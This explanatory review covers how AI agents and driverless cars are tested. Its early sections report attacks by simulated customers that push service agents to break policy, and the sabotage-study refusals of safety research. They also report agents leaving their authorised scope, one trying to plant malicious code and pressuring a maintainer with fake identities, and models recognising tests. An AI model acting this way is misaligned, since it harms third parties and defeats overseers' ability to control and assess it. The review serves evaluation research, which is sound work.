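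The attacker, CRAFT, divides the work among several language models. One picks out the relevant parts of the policy, others plan what the customer should claim and what to leave out, and another holds the conversation and adapts to the agent's replies. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, so it doesn't count if the agent fails the customer by getting confused and doing nothing.

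The table shows how often GPT-4o broke the airline's policy. Each row covers 80 conversations, four for each task.

| Simulated customer | Share of conversations | Share of tasks, at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| CRAFT without the policy analysis | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary τ-bench customer with a forbidden request | 42.5% | 60.0% |
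| "Do Anything Now", a well-known generic jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Knowing the policy clearly helped the attacker. But GPT-4o also broke the policy for 42.5% of ordinary customers who wanted something forbidden, so much of the problem was the agent's failure to apply its own rules. The right-hand column shows that difficulty varied between tasks. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed in over 99% of tasks. The actual figure was 85%, because the attacker failed in all four conversations on three of the 20 tasks.

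In the shop, CRAFT succeeded in only 2.5% of conversations with GPT-4o and 31.7% with Qwen2.5, the weakest agent. The identity rule may be easier to keep because the agent has a tool for checking it, whereas some airline rules depend on facts that a customer can misstate, such as whether they bought insurance. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each of the agent's replies worked best of the three defences, but with four attempts CRAFT still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks, averaged over five agent models. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

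CRAFT had access to the airline's full policy, which real customers often don't. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees neither the policy nor the agent's tools and has to work out from the conversation what might succeed. The benchmark's 2,852 tasks are variations on 17 scenarios set in a shop. Each attack has at least one legitimate counterpart, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everyone. In one attack, the customer wants a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address, without the necessary approval. In the legitimate version, the refund goes to a gift card already on the account.

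Averaged over six models, these attacks raised the failure rate by 17.5% compared with four earlier methods. It rose by another 17.0% when the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues designed this version to test whether a friendly start makes the agent more trusting. The increase could also occur because agents follow their instructions less reliably in longer conversations. A control with an equally long but unhelpful first half would help separate the two explanations. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried two defences, which lowered the failure rate by only 8% to 9%.

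"Failure" has a wider meaning here than in the CRAFT experiments, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. In many tasks, the customer asks for something the policy allows after the attack ends, and the agent also fails if it refuses this request. *FraudBench* (2026) makes a similar change for banks, where the right response to a fraudulent caller may be to refuse, call in a colleague or keep a security block in place.

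All these experiments assume that a language model can imitate a customer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias", the tendency of simulated users to be more cooperative than real ones, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. Adversarial instructions make them somewhat less polite, but a real fraudster who has spent weeks targeting one company may do things that no simulated customer tries. A database comparison can also give the wrong result if its reference answer is wrong. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), later audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

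### Automated auditors

Writing scenarios and tools for every new kind of misconduct takes a long time. Open-source auditing software automates much of this work. With Anthropic's Petri, a person describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then simulates the user and the results of the agent's tool calls over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Bloom, a related tool, starts from a description of one behaviour and writes the scenarios itself.

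The judge's errors matter because its scores determine which transcripts people read. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human labels on a sample. When misconduct is rare, even a judge that does well on that check can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain real misconduct, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 real cases and about 50 false ones. An auditor that keeps revising its scenarios to get higher scores may make this worse, as may any search guided by a fallible grader. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published a statistical framework that, according to AISI's own summary, measures a judge's reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question.

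AISI built on Petri to study whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarised the study, reports that AISI confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the safety research. These runs are rather like runs that satisfy a formula vacuously, since a model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it. The refusals could still be a problem for a company that wants safety research done.

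### Actions outside an authorised scope

In a cybersecurity test, the specification defines what the agent should attack. AISI calls it cheating when a model achieves its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 12.6% of tests. AISI staff read the transcripts before it publishes capability results. AISI writes that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, though it would not know of any such case, since successful cheating is by definition undetected.

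AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise later that month in which seven models had to find protected data in simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

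Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each on average. By the zero-failure bound, nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 30%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Nine in 43 is therefore not a reliable rate even for Mythos 5 in this exercise, and AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

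It is unclear which specification the agents broke. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it did not specify what internet use was allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. If a driverless car failed a test under similar conditions, a tester would suspect the specification and the test setup before the car.

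Those faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when their instructions were correct. GitHub, which hosts the software project, also confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service. Most people would say that an agent should know not to deceive a stranger into running malicious code, even if the prompt doesn't forbid it. AISI had relied on a similar assumption, writing that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

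In September, AISI tested for this behaviour on purpose, in a simulation that could not affect real people. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than its predecessors. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's filters were again switched off.

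This experiment addresses some of the doubts about July. AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly confine the agent to a list of local systems. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. But it often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human contractor who did the same might have a partial excuse under the original instructions, but hardly under the rewritten ones.

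OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in one comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both rankings can be correct, because the tests used different situations. Astra may have learned to respect a named target while still treating the wider internet as permitted when the task is hard. Neither percentage is a general rate of disobedience, and on this evidence, which model is more obedient depends on the situation.

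AISI concludes that records of earlier incidents help testers decide what to look for, but that finding new kinds of failure is still an open problem. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI turned the internet off for a later exercise. A setup error still gave the models more access at the start than the researchers had intended.

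### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model may have millions of conversations a day, and its developer can test only a small fraction of that number. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, 1,000 test conversations have a 99% chance of containing no such case, but ten million real ones will contain about a hundred.

Developers can sometimes forecast such failures from tests without failures. A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so every prompt has some probability of producing a given harmful answer. If the answer is short and specific, a developer with access to the model can compute that probability even when it is one in a billion. The developer can then study how the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises as the sample grows, much as engineers estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Anthropic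 researchers proposed such a method in 2025.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the harmful answer with probability 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 prompts, about 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts, although the developer would probably never have seen it happen in testing.

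The forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that the test prompts resemble real ones. If the tests are only in English and the model fails much more often in another language, the forecast will be too low. Deliberate attackers also don't choose prompts at random.

The calculation is much harder for agents. The same misconduct can unfold in so many ways over hundreds of steps that nobody can add up the probabilities of all the transcripts that contain it. Testers have to run the agent and count how often the misconduct occurs, or measure a more frequent early step, such as researching a project's maintainers. If that step occurs in 10% of runs and leads to an attack in 2% of those cases, the overall rate is 0.2%. But a few hundred runs would supply only a few dozen cases from which to estimate the 2% figure.

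### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it would in use. But an agent may notice that it is being tested, for example because the company names look invented or customers reply instantly. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its September results.

Recognizing a test can distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced pollution only when their software detected an emissions test. But an agent that believes the volunteers and their project are fictional may attack more readily because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In that case, 29.2% would overstate what Astra does in real networks. The targets in the July incident were real, but AISI could not establish when the agents understood this, and its evidence so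 far is mixed, so the incident doesn't settle the question.

Disguising a test better only partly prevents an agent from recognising it. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out that AISI was running it, identified one of the human operators, and inferred when some of AISI's research had taken place. But according to Nexairi Mentis, the models in the sabotage study could not reliably tell its scenarios from real use, so convincing tests seem possible for some tasks.

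Testers can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or ask it afterwards whether it suspected a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also vary the realism of a scenario and check whether the agent's behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only for the range of realism they tried.

Recognition weakens a null result more than almost anything else. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. After *n* independent tests without a violation, the usual bound of 3/*n* applies only to the product of the unrecognised share and the true failure rate *p*:

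$$(1-r)\,p \lesssim \frac{3}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If a model passes all 1,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 0.3%. The bound rises to 3% if it recognises 90% of them, and if it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound.

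## Studies of coverage measures

If a team has found no violations, whether high coverage should reassure them depends on what the coverage is a percentage of and whether test campaigns with higher coverage find more faults. Researchers have proposed many coverage measures for driverless cars, but few studies seem to have compared coverage scores with the faults found.

### Four things to count

In *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) reviewed 26 papers on coverage-based testing from the decade up to August 2019. Twelve did not explicitly name a coverage criterion, so the reviewers had to infer one from the tests. By their count, 12 of all 26 papers used requirement coverage, eight used scenario coverage and six used situation coverage. They have no separate category for combination coverage, the share of combinations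 of values that the tests have included.

Suppose a traffic light turns yellow during a test while the road is wet and a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. That test adds something different to each coverage measure.

| Coverage of | What it counts | What this run adds | What 100% can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | requirements that a test has assessed | the yellow-light rule | other ways in which the same rule can apply |
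| Scenarios | entries in a list of typical developments in traffic | "approaching a light as it changes" | harder versions of the same entry |
| Situations | circumstances that the car can face | yellow light, wet road, pedestrian waiting | the order and timing of events |
| Pairs of conditions | pairs of values | "wet road, pedestrian waiting" and every other pair present | faults that need three conditions |

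Scenario and situation coverage overlap in practice. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured both for the same tests and found that the scenario results added nothing to the situation results.

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage in 2015. They wanted a coverage measure to be a percentage, with 100% achievable in practice, according to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). Kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage because there is no total to divide by. Neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many failures there are.

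Covering 100% of the combinations of factors quickly becomes infeasible. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that teams mostly look at one factor at a time, or at two or three together. They instead represent a traffic scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction" as edges. A program then calculates what share of the road users belong to a pattern from a list. The same patterns work for scenes with three cars or thirty, although someone still has to specify them.

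A planned test may also fail to create the planned situation. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta) generates motorway scenarios from combinations of conditions in a formal model. After each run, a monitor checks whether the car satisfied its requirement and, separately, whether the intended scenario occurred. If another car was supposed to cut in but never got ahead, the run may have been safe, but it did not test how the system handles cut-ins. A team that counts planned tests will therefore overstate its coverage.

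### Covering the ways a rule can apply

Requirement coverage counts a rule as fully covered after one relevant test. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name that tries to test each distinct way a traffic rule can come to apply. The rules are written in temporal logic as "if A, then B". STADA builds its tests from the precondition, A, to avoid vacuous runs, in which A never holds.

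One of their examples is a precondition for being overtaken: some vehicle is to the left of the tested car or behind it, and later a car is ahead. STADA proceeds as follows:

1. It splits each "or" into three cases that exclude each other. Here they are left only, behind only, and both.
2. For each case it draws graphs with road users as nodes. Each edge records a relation and when it has to hold: at the start, at the next moment or eventually. The user sets how many road users of each kind a graph may contain.
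3. It discards impossible graphs, such as those with one vehicle both ahead of and behind the car, and removes duplicates.
4. For each remaining graph it builds an opening scene and picks routes that differ from each other as much as possible.
5. During the simulation it slows vehicles ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind, because most traffic rules apply only at close range. A monitor then checks whether the precondition occurred.

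The number of cases can grow quickly. One rule applies when the car starts to follow another vehicle too closely, which happens once it is too close, in the same lane, and behind. Just before that, at least one of these three conditions must have been false, which allows 2<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 7 starting points. Saha and colleagues consider four of these to be physically possible.

Coverage of a rule can be measured by three criteria. The finest is the share of the distinct ways the rule's precondition can arise that occurred during testing. The middle one compares cases that differ in exactly one condition, to check that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The coarsest counts a rule as covered if its precondition arose at all.

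The experiment used eight rules from Virginia's traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one of them, in the simulator CARLA. Two learned driving agents, TransFuser++ and InterFuser, controlled the tested car in separate runs. STADA ran 80 simulations with each. Two of the three baselines placed vehicles at random, one with as many vehicles as STADA and the other with ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, used an early version of GPT-4 to write scenario programs from plain descriptions. Where the results for the two agents differed, the table gives both.

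| Method | Ways covered (of 15) | One-condition changes (of 13) | Preconditions reached (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Random, ten times the vehicles | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Random | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| ScenicNL | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 |

On the finest criterion, STADA covered 80% and the best baseline covered 33%. STADA passed 33% after 10 to 12 simulations, while the baseline ran 80, so Saha and colleagues say that STADA matches the baseline with a sixth of the simulations. The real saving may be smaller, because the baseline's coverage was levelling off by the end of its 80 runs and had probably come close to 33% with fewer.

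ScenicNL was also at a disadvantage because its programs compiled for only three of the eight rules, so 44 of its 80 runs counted as empty. None of the baselines was the kind of guided search that finds violations in other experiments.

STADA failed to cover some preconditions. One required two vehicles to arrive at a junction in the same twentieth of a second, which no method achieved. When Saha and colleagues relaxed it to "eventually both at the junction", STADA covered it. Another required the car to overtake by using the oncoming lane. STADA planned such routes, but neither agent followed them. A cautious agent can therefore lower a test suite's coverage, however good the test generator is.

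The choice of denominator also affects the score. Counting the six ways that Saha and colleagues ruled out as impossible would lower STADA's score from 80% to 57%. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the score then depends on someone's judgement of what can happen on a road.

Saha and colleagues do not report how often either agent broke a rule, although their monitor could have checked this. So the experiment shows that STADA creates more of the relevant situations, but not that it finds more faults. Creating these situations is still necessary for finding some faults. Only STADA got a car to overtake a bicycle, and a method that never produces this situation cannot find a car that passes bicycles too closely.

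### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Testers of ordinary software have long measured *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. They usually assume that tests with higher coverage detect more errors. Simple comparisons nearly always support this assumption, because larger sets of tests both cover more code and find more errors.

Suppose a team divides driving into 50 equally common types of scenario, and the car has a fault that occurs at random in 1% of runs, whatever the type. Ten random tests cover about 18% of the types and have a 10% chance of finding the fault. A hundred tests cover about 87% and have a 63% chance. Coverage and fault detection rise together even though the fault is unrelated to scenario type. Among campaigns of exactly 100 tests, those that covered more types would be no more likely to find the fault.

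A fair comparison therefore needs test suites of equal size. In a 2014 study of ordinary software, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes controlled for suite size and found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the ability to detect faults. A larger suite is still better, but for deciding when to stop testing, the number of tests would be just as good a guide as coverage and is easier to count.

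Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because every image passes through much the same code. In 2017, researchers instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. Many variants followed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and, as of May 2025, counts 19 studies of how well such measures and the methods built on them work.

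The results for neuron coverage are mostly discouraging. Test-generation programs often raise it by altering images in ways that also tend to make a network fail. In 2019, Li et al. concluded that these alterations largely explained why high-coverage tests had found so many errors. Comparing test suites of equal size would not have corrected for the alterations. On natural inputs, Li et al. found no significant correlation between this kind of coverage and misclassification.

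*Surprise coverage*, which is based on how much the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data, is a better indicator of errors than neuron-based coverage. In 2024, Yan et al. compared suites of equal size that contained different shares of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the network. Surprise coverage was higher for suites that revealed more errors, while neuron-based coverage was not. This might have been an easy test for surprise coverage, because adversarial examples are unusual by design. But Wang et al. found that surprise coverage was also the better indicator of natural errors.

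Surprise coverage tracks errors, but it is a poor guide to the variety of a test suite because it hardly responds when the suite includes more classes of object. Neuron coverage tends to rise with the number of classes, but it is a poor guide to errors.

A 2025 study by Zhou et al. used metamorphic testing and found that some coverage measures correlated with the rate of violations, but the correlation changed with the size of the test set, the dataset and the relation between runs that the tests checked. It is also unclear whether coverage works better than the much simpler method of testing the inputs that the network is least certain about. Two of the studies favoured uncertainty, while Wang et al. favoured a version of surprise coverage. Guo and colleagues conclude that raising structural coverage does not necessarily find more errors.

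Most of this research is about networks that interpret images, and its results may not carry over to measures that count traffic scenarios. Franco-Vivo's experiment gives some reason for caution. Simulated pedestrians stood beside a straight road, and a test counted as interesting if one of them stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated decision-making produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage, because the simulation stopped each test as soon as it became interesting and so passed through fewer situations. A team that chose its pedestrians by situation coverage would have picked the less useful ones. Franco-Vivo did not count how often the car failed, so this experiment doesn't connect coverage with faults either.

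Researchers could plant known faults in a car's driving software, assemble many test campaigns with the same number of runs but different coverage, and compare how many of the faults each campaign finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the experiment would still directly test the assumption that campaigns with higher coverage find more faults.

### Coverage of recorded traffic

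Developers often take their test scenarios from recordings of real traffic, so situations missing from the recordings can also be missing from the tests. De Gelder and colleagues measured such gaps in HighD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car. A program then looked for ten categories of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in, and attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left".

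Their main measure checks whether each tag occurs at least *n* times in each category:

$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\ \sum_{c\in C}\min\big(n,\,N(l,c)\big)$$

Here, *L* is the set of tags, *C* is the set of categories, and *N*(*l*, *c*) is the number of recorded scenarios in category *c* with tag *l*. Taking the minimum prevents thousands of ordinary scenarios from compensating for a missing rare one. With *n* = 10, HighD scores 100%. With *n* = 100, the published counts give about 97%, because nine of the 180 combinations of tag and category have fewer than 100 scenarios. For example, only 17 of the merges into an occupied lane had a vehicle alongside on the left.

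The score of 100% is less impressive because the tags match the recordings. HighD contains only cars and trucks, the only two vehicle types among the tags. Adding a tag for motorcycles would create ten empty combinations and lower the score to about 95%.

Another of their measures, the share of recorded time during which at least one scenario is taking place, came to about 75%. During the other 25%, no other vehicle was doing anything on their list, though most readers would assume that this time contained something the researchers had overlooked. They note that adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise the score to 100% without changing the data. Any set of recordings would score 100% if the only two categories were "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway".

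Another measure was the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any scenario category, so a low score can indicate that categories are missing.

All these figures depend on correct labels. A program that labels cut-ins where there were none will raise the measured coverage. The risk is greatest for rare events, which testers most want to find. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 kinds of conflict from a large study of human drivers. People label some video clips, a vision-language model learns from them to label many more, and a smaller model learns to predict those labels from the car's own sensor data. Suppose that one kind of conflict never occurs in 10,000 clips, but the labeller wrongly reports it in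 0.1% of them. The database will then seem to contain ten examples, enough for full credit at *n* = 10.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

Every measure described so far needs a list of what there is to cover. But Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type of scenario can always turn up on real roads. Statistics can help estimate how likely that is.

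The *Good–Turing rule* uses the types that have appeared only once. Suppose a team has recorded 2,000 drives, each with one main scenario type, and 40 of the drives show a type that appears in no other drive. The chance that the next drive shows a new type is then about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{40}{2{,}000}=2\%$$

For a drive chosen at random from the 2,000, the chance that its type is missing from the other 1,999 is exactly 40 in 2,000. If the next drive resembles the recorded ones, its chance of being of a new type should be about the same.

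The 2% is the probability that the next drive will be of a type the team has not yet seen, not the share of all types that remain unseen. A single missing type that made up 2% of driving would almost certainly have appeared in 2,000 drives, so there are probably many missing types, each very rare. The estimate rests on only 40 drives, so chance could shift it by a third or more in either direction.

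*Good–Turing frequency estimation* describes the method in terms of species. A biologist who has trapped beetles in one wood all summer can estimate the chance that the next beetle caught there will be a new species, but can learn little from that catch about another wood or about winter. Similarly, the drives must be independent samples of the traffic in which the car will operate. If they all took place in dry weather, the 2% doesn't include anything that happens only on snow.

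Scenario types, unlike beetle species, depend on where someone draws the lines, so the estimate can take almost any value. If "cut-in by a van" and "cut-in by a car" are separate types, the van cut-in may have appeared only once. Merging such pairs might reduce the 40 once-only types to 15, which would lower the estimate to 0.75%. If each type includes the exact speed, every drive is unique and the estimate is 100%. If the only types are "motorway" and "other road", the estimate is probably zero.

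Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use a neural network to sort motorway scenarios into clusters. The network can produce catalogues with different numbers of categories, so someone still has to choose among them. For testing, a sensible catalogue would separate two scenarios if the car might handle one and fail in the other, but the test team rarely knows that beforehand.

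The rule also does not account for how dangerous a new type is. A new type may be harmless, such as an unusual trailer, or the car may be unable to handle it.

Applying the rule to failures would be more useful to a team. If eight of 1,000 random runs each showed a kind of failure seen in no other run, the next run would have about a 0.8% chance of showing a new kind. The rule does not work for a guided search, because the runs are not independent samples.

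### What authorities ask to be covered

Regulators mostly describe coverage in words. In 2021, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum set out the multi-pillar test method, a proposed framework for approving automated vehicles. It combines simulation, track tests and road tests with audits and the monitoring of vehicles in use. According to de Gelder and colleagues, the test scenarios must adequately cover the operational design domain.

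Binding rules exist for particular uses. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The EU rules require manufacturers to test critical scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable, as well as those they have observed in traffic. The UN has since drafted rules for automated driving systems in general.

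"Adequately" is hard to check without a numerical threshold, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work. The authority would also have to fix the list of categories first, because a manufacturer could otherwise meet nearly any percentage by choosing broad ones. ISO 34503, which covers how to describe an operational design domain, and ISO 34504, which lists tags for scenarios, provide a starting point.

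Compliance with the duty to test foreseeable scenarios is harder to express as a percentage. A driver walking along a motorway lane after a breakdown is easy to foresee but may not appear in any recording, so a database could reach 100% coverage without including this scenario.

Owners may also use a car outside the conditions it was designed for. If the design domain excludes snow but the car is sold in Norway, tests can cover the whole domain without covering winter driving there. De Gelder and colleagues call for research on how to measure how fully a design domain covers the conditions a car actually meets.

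## Track trials, incident records and release decisions

A violation found in simulation is only a prediction of how the real car would behave, which testers can check by staging the same scenario on a closed track. Once the car is in service, incidents also reveal problems that earlier testing missed.

### From the simulator to the track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car, a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates partway. Three numbers define each test: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car has to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian throughout:

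$$\mathbf{G}(\text{distance} > 2.5)$$

The researchers first ran 1,294 tests in a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California, and about 2% violated the formula. They then picked seven of these tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were similar to tests that failed, and two had passed, as had all the tests similar to them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road in place of the pedestrian.

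| Test | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests (62.5%) violated the formula on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other tests, 14 (93.3%) passed. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore seems useful for choosing which tests to stage. The 62.5% is very uncertain, because eight runs are compatible with a true violation rate from about 24% to 91%, and they repeat only two tests at one street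 corner.

The simulated margins predicted the track results much less well. Of the marginal tests, only the one with the widest margin in simulation produced a violation on the track. In the test with the narrowest margin, the car never came within 7 metres of the dummy. One run of a supposedly safe test passed by only 29 centimetres.

The robustness value was also lower in one track run without a collision (1.58 metres) than in the run with the collision (2.06 metres). Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side, so a pedestrian 1.58 metres from the centre can stand beside the door untouched. They plan to measure between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian instead.

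Some of the differences between simulation and track came from the equipment, such as a dummy that a person started by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. They measured the worst deviation between paths, counting one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11, compared with about 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. They conclude that the simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

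The track runs also helped explain the failures. In four of the six violations, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision followed a perception failure in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At 10 to 15 minutes each, all 1,294 tests would have taken at least 215 hours, so some preselection is unavoidable, but it can introduce bias. Some simulated failures involved a pedestrian who set off late, which was hard to stage with the equipment, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether those failures occur on a real road.

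### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This rule needs little interpretation compared with a duty not to "hinder" pedestrians, and a program could check compliance from a recording. Waymo's driverless taxis broke the rule repeatedly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it.

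Most of the documented violations come from Austin, Texas. The school district there had counted 19 by late November, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from NHTSA's director of defect investigations. The count reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and federal investigators later looked into another incident on 25 March. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

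These figures partly depend on how violations were recorded. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without such cameras could have had as many violations without recording any.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

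On this account, the main gap was in the specification. Two reasonable requirements, stopping for school buses and not blocking them, conflicted, and the software prioritized the wrong one. A rulebook that ranked the school bus law higher would have resolved the conflict, and Waymo's update did roughly that.

There was probably also a gap in the scenarios or the oracle, though this is an inference. According to Waymo, the features for priority vehicles predated the August release and had not caused such behaviour before it. A test in which the new software waited long enough beside a stopped bus should have revealed the problem before release. Either Waymo ran no such test, or it ran one and nothing flagged the result, but it is unclear from the recall report which happened.

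Waymo's explanation also doesn't cover every violation. The company links 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December. If any of the nine violations in Atlanta happened before the August release, they must also have had a different cause.

### Whether the school-bus fix held

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, so Waymo's cars still broke the rule at least occasionally after the update.

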